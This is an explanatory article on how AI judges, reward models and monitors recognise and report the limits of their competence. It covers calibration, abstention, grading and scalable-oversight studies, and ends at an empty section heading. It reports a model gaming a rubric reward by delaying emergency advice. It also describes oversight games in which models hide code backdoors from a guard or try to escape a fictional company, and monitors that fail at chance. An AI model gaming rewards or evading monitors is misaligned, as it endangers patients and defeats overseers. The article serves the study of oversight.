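# Teaching AI overseers to recognize and declare the limits of their own competence

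## What does it mean for an AI overseer to know the limits of its competence?

An AI overseer is an AI system that evaluates another AI system's work or conduct. Most overseers today are large language models, as are the systems that write the text and code they review. Organisations use them because people cannot read as fast as models write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. An overseer's decision on a single case is its verdict. Some cases will be beyond its competence, and anyone who relies on its verdicts needs to know which ones. What the overseer reports about this is its competence report, which can be a probability, a stated reason, or an abstention (declining to give a verdict).

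### Judges, reward models and monitors

A judge grades an output or picks the better of two. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe whose note of a consultation leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returned. A second model grades the note against a rubric with no item for follow-up instructions, so the note passes. Adding the item may not be enough. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges across eight designs did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at catching added or altered content.

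A reward model produces a score that another model learns to raise. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of replies, with no written criteria for what the score means. If those people tended to choose the longer reply, a chatbot trained on the score drifts towards longer replies. A judge with a rubric can also supply the training signal. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a clinical study in which the reward summed the items of a rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points with extra advice. On criteria that physicians had held back from training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. A blind spot in a reward therefore does more damage than a single grading error, because training spreads its effect across the model's answers.

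A monitor reads an AI system's actions or transcripts and looks for misconduct or failure. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) sets out to measure this approach. *The Oversight Gap* (Xin Xu, 2026) studies a simpler monitor. In its setting, an assistant serves many customers from one system. A customer asks for the delivery address on file, and the assistant states one. The monitor sees only that exchange and must approve the reply or block it as a leak of someone else's data.

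Overseers matter most where people can no longer check the work themselves. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker evaluator reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) frames the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, strong models argue over a hard question and break it into smaller disagreements until they reach one that a limited judge can settle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that any such scheme must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

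That spares the judge much of the work, but the judge still has to decide the last small disagreement correctly, and nothing in the debate shows when it can't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A judge that could flag the disagreements it was unable to decide would at least show its operators where the method had stopped working.

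### Being competent, knowing it and saying so

An AI overseer's competence on a class of cases is how often its verdicts are right. It knows the limits of that competence, in the sense used here, if something inside it differs between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and a suitable question or measurement can reveal that difference. It declares those limits if the difference reaches the person or program that acts on its verdict. Being competent, knowing the limits and declaring them often do not go together.

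Models are often competent at a task without reporting the limits of their competence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models grade answers to 3,800 medical questions. Raters could label each answer correct or incorrect, or choose "Abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge confidently. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as an individual physician did (0.694 against 0.709 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). It abstained on none of its 19,000 ratings, while the physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. That trend is rough because the physicians agreed poorly about which questions were hard, but this doesn't affect the finding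 that Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. The finding doesn't show whether the model had no internal sign of its weak cases or had one and never used the label.

Haoran Xu (2026) found a way to separate those two possibilities in *Cherry-pick Override*. The judges checked factual claims against evidence and could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. Of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45. Xu then gave each model the same evidence in a fresh conversation, without mentioning a verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of its 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. On claims where the models had correctly given a one-sided verdict, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the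 time, respectively.

So the information was available but did not affect the verdict. However, the question directs attention to the conflict, so it cannot show that the model used the same information while judging. The finding is limited to these two models because two others failed Xu's validity check for the question.

An overseer can also abstain without knowing anything useful about its limits. The weakest judge in the physicians' study, Gemma 3 4B, abstained the most, on 6.4% of ratings, but its rate barely rose with difficulty, from 5.3% on the easiest questions to 7.5% on the hardest. Qwen3-4B, the next weakest, abstained slightly more on easy questions than on hard ones. A physician asked to review those abstentions would be looking at an almost random set of cases. By contrast, a small model that guesses whether advanced proofs are correct is a poor judge of them, but it is safe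 to use if it marks every such verdict as a guess.

### Limits of ability and limits of evidence

An overseer has reached an ability limit when it lacks the knowledge or skill to judge a case that a better judge could decide on the same evidence. In the clinical grading study, Gemma 3 4B had enough material for a good verdict but could not make use of it. Gemma and Gemini 3 Flash graded the same answers to the same questions, but Gemma's agreement with the physicians, a kappa of 0.327, was less than half as high as Gemini's.

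An evidence limit is different because no judge could decide the case from what the overseer sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs, which is reasonable, since the reply reads like proper caution. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

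The two limits call for different remedies, because a stronger judge helps with the first but does little for the second. On the set of annotated answers that the house example comes from, the most capable judge that Kumar and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source passages, while a mid-tier judge with the passages scored 0.336. (F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of complaints that were justified.) General knowledge can fill in some of what is missing. An overseer that reports only "I am not sure" doesn't tell its operators whether to pay for a better model or supply another document.

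For monitors, Xin Xu puts the evidence limit into a formula. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of exchanges when nothing has leaked and $P_1$ the distribution when something has. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, and for any monitor that sees a single exchange it satisfies

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

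The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when leaks and clean replies look exactly alike and 1 when no exchange could be both. If the leaked address is as plausible as the customer's own, TV is 0 and the best possible score is 50%, which is chance. Xu's nine language-model monitors scored about that, and no improvement in the models could have raised it. In the easiest condition, TV is 1 because the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, while the monitors averaged 60.9%.

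This second shortfall cannot come from the evidence, but it is also an odd kind of ability limit, because the models clearly know that a blood type is not an address. When Xin Xu told them to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Competence here therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of commercial AI scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A competence report collected under one prompt may be a poor guide to the same model's competence under another.

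Older terminology draws different distinctions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, where a model abstains because it cannot recover the right answer in some region of its inputs, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because an input is too unlike its training data. Ambiguity in this sense can come from a missing input or from a model too simple for the task, so it includes limits of both evidence and ability. Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. For an overseer, even aleatoric uncertainty may disappear once someone shows it the right passage.

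### Measuring a competence report

An overseer can attach to each verdict a probability that the verdict is right. It is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which its confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

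Two further measures deal with the size of the stated probabilities. For $N$ verdicts, let $p_i$ be the confidence in verdict $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared gap between them:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and an overseer that always says 50% scores 0.25. An overseer minimises its expected score by stating the probability it actually has, the property that makes such scores usable as training rewards. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

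$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) credits calibration metrics to Naeini and colleagues (2015). The result depends on the choice of bins, since overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out.

Two judges each grade 100 cases and get 80 right. Judge A reports 80% confidence on every case. Judge B reports 95% on 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Judge A's confidence doesn't help find its 20 errors, but 17 of Judge B's 20 errors are among the 40 cases where it was less confident. A third judge, Judge C, gives the same verdicts as B and sorts them into the same two groups, but reports 99% confidence on the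 first group and 90% on the second.

| Judge | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| C | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 0.154 | 0.78 | 0.169 |

If an operator accepts only Judge B's 95% verdicts, coverage (the share of cases that receive a verdict) is 60%, and the accepted error rate (the share of those verdicts that are wrong) is 3 in 60, or 5%. Somebody else must decide the other 40 cases, 23 of which Judge B had right. With Judge A, any threshold accepts either all of the verdicts, 20% of which are wrong, or none. Judge C has the worst Brier score of the three, but an operator who had checked its past verdicts could use it exactly as well as B by setting the threshold at 95%. An operator who took C's 90% confidence at face value would accept all of its verdicts.

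In machine classification, the option to decline is called the reject option. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, which should refuse whenever no candidate character is probable enough. Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what can be guaranteed when a learner has only a finite sample of examples. They paired a classifier with a second function that selects which inputs it will answer, and defined coverage and error on the accepted cases much as above. If the right rule is one of a finite list, a learner can avoid all errors by declining whenever the rules still consistent with its examples disagree, and it declines less as examples accumulate. For infinite families of rules there is no such general guarantee, and in the worst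 case the learner must decline every input. Later work on finite-sample guarantees allows a small error rate instead of requiring zero.

Chow's approach also shows that the threshold should depend on the penalties for errors and referrals. Suppose the penalty is five units for a wrong verdict and one for a referral to a person. A verdict with probability $p$ of being right then has an average penalty of $5(1-p)$, so the judge should decline whenever $p$ is below 80%. Under this rule, Judge B makes 3 errors and 40 referrals, for a total penalty of 55 units. Judge A's total is 100 units whether it answers every case or none. Judge C's total is also 100, because its inflated figures put all its verdicts above the threshold, including the 40 it had in effect already picked out as doubtful.

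## Can an AI judge grade work it could not do itself?

An AI judge is most likely to reach the limit of its ability when it grades a system more capable than itself. Scalable oversight is meant for these cases, and it depends on answers being easier to check than to find.

Checking work is sometimes clearly easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes little more than one multiplication. Mathematicians can write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a program checks every step, however long the proof took to find. One false step can also be enough to reject a long argument, even if the checker doesn't know how to repair it.

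The opposing view is that an ordinary answer does not contain what a judge needs to check it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) give an accounting question about a business that leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense for the first nine months is $7,875, because a simplified rule for low-value leases lets the business spread its payments evenly. To confirm that figure, a judge must know the rule and do the calculation, which is the whole original task. A judge that doesn't know the rule can't tell that a tidy answer is wrong when it treats the telephone lease like any other.

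### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 such questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. They first had to correct 15 of the 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, because these were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts gave each of the 1,200 responses three marks. The researchers set aside the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

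Five of the models then acted as judges. Experts had already marked these models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. It either picked the correct response from a pair or marked a single response correct or incorrect. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

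| Judge | Could it answer? | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, own answer | Pairs, expert answer | Single, no reference | Single, own answer | Single, expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
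| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts less on questions it could not answer than on questions it could. No judge scored above 0.18 on single responses to the questions it could not answer. Judges often did worse on pairs of responses when they used their own answers as the reference, because those answers were wrong and the judges graded by them. Using the expert's answer instead restored most of the lost agreement. With the expert's answer, the small Qwen model reached 0.56 on single responses to questions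 it could not answer, while GPT-4o without a reference reached only 0.46 on questions it could answer.

Questions that a judge cannot answer also tend to be harder in general, so something other than the judge's inability to answer them might make them hard to grade. But the judges' scores recovered when they were given an expert's answer, which counts against this explanation because the questions and responses were the same. Comparisons between a judge's two rows are rougher than comparisons along a row, because kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. This may be why GPT-4o, with the expert's answer, scored higher on single responses to questions it could not answer than on those it could. The margins of error for those scores are also wide, at up to 0.14 either way.

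The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the expert's. With a reference that people had altered to make it wrong, agreement fell to 0.21. An operator can therefore have a model draft the references and pay experts only to verify them. There is still no source of references for questions that the experts cannot answer either.

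The judges date from 2024, when no judge tested on another benchmark, KUDGE, scored above 70% on graduate-level questions. Current models can answer many more of the finance questions, so repeating the test would now require harder questions. The study also suggests finding an overseer's weak cases by checking whether it could have answered the question itself. This works only if the model or someone else can tell when its answer is wrong.

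### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen judges on four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference answer with a false one and told the judges to grade by the reference. The judges needed only to compare each answer with the false reference and should have marked it correct if the two matched.

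Many judges failed to grade by the reference answer they were given when it was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers as instructed with the true references, but only 49.8% when the researchers substituted random answers of the same type. The most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. Judges' accuracy fell most on stable facts, which models have probably learned firmly, and least on facts that change quickly.

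GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points, so not every strong judge has this problem. Larger models were not always better within a family, but models trained to reason at length did better. The standard Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the random science references, while its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its loss on random science references from 48.7 to 66.2 points but narrowed its loss on plausible ones from 22.0 to 17.8. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss on random references to 34.1 points.

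A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges recognise a deliberately wrong reference, ignore it and grade correctly. For oversight, the greater danger is a mistaken judge that overrules a correct reference, and substituting false references cannot test for that. A second experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing it. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, they compared its grading under the true reference with its grading under its own wrong answer. On the one dataset they plotted, the two accuracies were nearly equal, so judges graded about as well when the reference contradicted their answer as when it matched. This fits the recovery in the finance study and may mean that models hold their wrong beliefs less firmly than their right ones.

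### Grading proofs

Proofs should be easier for an AI to judge than short answers, because the reasoning is written out. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. The paper compares its grades with those of human experts for 14 public models on 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad problems. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader and the experts correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

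These figures tell us little about how accurately the grader scores any single proof. Suppose its errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 7-point scale. The error in an average over 30 proofs then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.37 points. A grader that is too generous by one point on every proof would also get the same correlation, because adding a point to every system's average leaves it unchanged. ProofAutoGrader can therefore rank systems well while often misgrading individual proofs. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, and they recommend using it alongside human graders.

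They also tested judges on 1,000 single proofs, without references or guidelines. The judge placed each proof in one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The proofs were for the same advanced problems the models had attempted themselves, so their grading can be compared with their proof writing.

| Model | Points earned writing proofs | Proofs placed in the right category | Average grading error (share of scale) |
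|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

These results give both sides of the dispute some support. OpenAI's o3 earned a fifth of the available points for writing proofs but graded proofs well above chance, so it must have been able to judge some work it could not do. Google's Deep Think system earned three times as many points as o3 and still put half the proofs in the wrong category, though its errors were slightly smaller on average than o3's. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to grade other attempts at it. Unlike the finance study, these totals do not show whether each model graded better on the problems it had solved.

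Either references or averaging could explain ProofAutoGrader's advantage over these judges. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured the effect of references on the grading of single proofs. They planted errors that should lose particular marks in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and models graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises a grade by the square of its distance from the expert's. Two human experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. With a reference solution and marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, a standard that some educational testers use for automated scoring. Without these aids, the best model scored 0.53.

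Some judges scored each item in the marking scheme independently of the others. One solution to the sixth problem began with the wrong graph, which made the later steps worthless, and experts gave it 0. Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for the graph but gave full credit for steps that relied on it, and its grades averaged 5.25 over 16 attempts. It was also too lenient about errors it had identified. It gave 7 in all 16 attempts to a proof that experts graded 5, and in one attempt it treated an algebraic error as a typo.

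Weaker judges often matched a proof's wording to the marking scheme without checking the proof's substance. When Kimi K2.5 had only the problem and the proof, it listed six major faults in another worthless solution and gave it an average of 0.69. With the reference and marking scheme added, it gave the same solution 7 out of 7 every time. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 Mini made similar mistakes, and all three models had lower weighted kappa with the extra material. Like the fact-checking judges in Haoran Xu's experiment, Kimi missed faults under one prompt that it found under another.

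Repeating the grading did not help, because the errors were systematic. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. Taking the majority vote gave a weighted kappa of 0.454, against 0.449 for a single attempt, and the grades were still about 1.4 points too high on average. Anyone who took agreement between attempts as a sign of competence would have trusted the unanimous 7 out of 7. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by making the model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then rate the arguments. This raised Gemini's weighted kappa to 0.625 and left its grades only about a third of a point too high on average, but the method needs a reference solution.

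The test is small, and the researchers planted the errors themselves, so it may not reflect the mistakes models make in their own proofs. Its models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

### Why high agreement can hide failure on hard cases

Developers often validate a judge by the share of its verdicts that match human labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an audit of this practice, covering 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. It compares raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

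$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the human labellers use each verdict. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

In the audit, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 10.4 percentage points on RewardBench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 38.6 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is hard to interpret. *Reliability without Validity* equates 85% agreement there with a kappa of about 0.48, which requires chance agreement of about 71%. But it also describes the labels as balanced between the first response, the second response and a tie, which would put chance agreement at 33% and kappa at about 0.78. The warning about raw agreement holds, but the conversion from 85% agreement to a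 kappa of 0.48 should not be applied to other judges.

Kappa corrects for chance, but it still averages over easy and hard cases, so a respectable score can hide failure on the hard ones. Suppose a judge decides 100 pairs in which each response is equally likely to be the better one, and gets 76 of 80 easy pairs right and 10 of 20 hard ones. Its raw agreement is 86% and its kappa is 0.72, but on the hard pairs its kappa is 0, no better than chance. The same judge would score lower on a benchmark with a larger share of hard pairs. Krumdick and colleagues exposed this kind of failure by splitting the results according to whether the judge could answer the question.

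A good score on one benchmark also did not reliably predict a good score on another. In the audit, some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Two judges already used in production gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with reliability above 0.95, but the order in which the responses appeared severely biased them. They were consistent partly because they repeated the same mistake, as with the unanimous votes on olympiad proofs.

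### How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

The studies so far test judges on fixed sets of work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead treat oversight as a contest in which a Guard tries to catch or resist an opponent they call Houdini. The four oversight games mentioned earlier are theirs. In each game, models play both roles against one another, and each model gets one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

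$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

These ratings measure skill at one game in one role. To relate them to general capability, Engels and colleagues use each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' replies. The researchers expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once more capability no longer helps. The skill of programs that language models wrote to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

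On the rising part of the curve, let the Guard's general capability be $g$ and Houdini's be $g + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. Write the two lines as $E_G = a_G + m_G\,g$ and $E_H = a_H + m_H(g + \Delta)$. Substituting them into the formula for $p$ gives

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a_G - a_H + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H\,\Delta}{400}.$$

For a given Guard, success therefore falls along an S-shaped curve as the gap widens, and $m_H$ sets how fast it falls. If extra capability doesn't make Houdini better at the game, $m_H$ is 0 and the gap makes no difference. If Houdini's slope is steeper than the Guard's, oversight gets harder as both models improve, even if the gap between them stays the same.

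The effect of capability on performance varied widely across the four games. In Debate, where the judge played the Guard, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning on the main set of questions. Wargames, in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, where five villagers look for one hidden opponent, both roles improved with capability, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, one model (Houdini) hides a flaw in a program and another (the Guard) tries to find it, and Houdini's rating rose much faster with capability than the Guard's.

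The steep slope in Backdoor Code, the result that looks worst for oversight, mostly reflects programming skill, so it is weak evidence that stronger models can hide flaws better. Houdini also lost if its altered program failed the original tests or if the hidden flaw did not work. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

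Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next, and so on. Every step must succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give a 64% chance overall. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the best number of steps gave success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The researchers calculated all four rates from the fitted lines and did not run the chains.

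These rates are poor estimates for real oversight. The opponents were prompted to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The calculation also assumes that a failure at one step does not affect the next. The differences in slope are more useful, because they suggest that the same gap in general capability can be harmless in one task and serious in another. If so, an overseer's limits have to be measured task by task. The games also recorded only who won, so a Guard that doubted its verdict counted the same as one that was completely fooled. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how many defeats an option to abstain would have prevented.

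## Can a model predict whether it will succeed at a task?

An overseer has to decide whether to take a case before anyone checks its verdict, and often nobody checks it at all. If it could estimate its chance of being right, it could decline the cases it would probably get wrong. Most research on such estimates has models predict their success at tasks they do themselves, such as answering trivia questions or repairing software, rather than at judging. An answer key or a test program can then show whether they succeeded. This evidence is indirect, but it is relevant to the finance study's idea that a judge is weak on the questions it could not have answered itself.

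### Two early measures

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. It measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct, and P(IK), short for "I know", the probability it assigns to knowing the answer to a question.

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "(A)" as its next output when a new prompt shows it its own answer to a question and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model never has to write down a number. Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, but with 20 examples they were reasonably well calibrated. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts before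 asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions.

A model forecasts its success with P(IK), which it gives before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to each model and trained it on 30 of that model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing stories, where it gave almost everything a low probability. Adding story completion, arithmetic and code to the training data raised the story score to 0.853.

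P(IK) also responded to evidence. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question. This happened although they had trained the predictor only on questions without added text. An overseer that lacks the evidence for a task should likewise report low confidence, then higher confidence once it receives that evidence. However, wrong hints about how to solve a mathematics problem partly misled the predictor.

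Two other results are less encouraging for overseers. When the researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even the largest model chose that option too rarely, much as Gemini 3 Flash never used "Abstain" when it graded clinical answers. Models further trained on human preferences were also badly miscalibrated. One adjustment to their output probabilities largely fixed this, but it requires access to those probabilities. Later studies mostly ask the model to state a number instead.

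### Forecasts before the work begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail somewhat better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, as measured by AUROC. The Claude family was an exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and apparently had higher AUROCs, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

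Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its "forecast", so the results may understate what such a model would report in normal use.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models of different sizes on terminal tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is a frontier model. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it with further training for terminal work. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. The overestimate in the table is the average forecast minus the true success rate, in percentage points.

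| Model | Solved, TBLite | Overestimate, TBLite | Solved, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

GLM-5.2, the frontier model, was the least overconfident because it solved more tasks, not because its forecasts were more modest. On TBLite, the easier benchmark, the figures imply average forecasts of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Size can't fully explain the differences in overconfidence, since the two small models are the same size and one overestimated itself far more than the other. The study included only one frontier model, so we can't say how typical GLM-5.2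 is.

The forecasts were also less accurate than always predicting each model's overall success rate. On TBLite, their Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, while predicting the overall rate would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24.

Not every model is overconfident. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that process images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading charts. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated themselves. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted accuracies 12 and 18 points below what they achieved, so an operator who lowered every model's forecast would have made these two forecasts less accurate. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and achieved 87%, but its average hid errors on individual tasks that cancelled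 out. It predicted its lowest accuracy for finding details in high-resolution images, where it achieved 94%, one of its best results.

### Learning from failure

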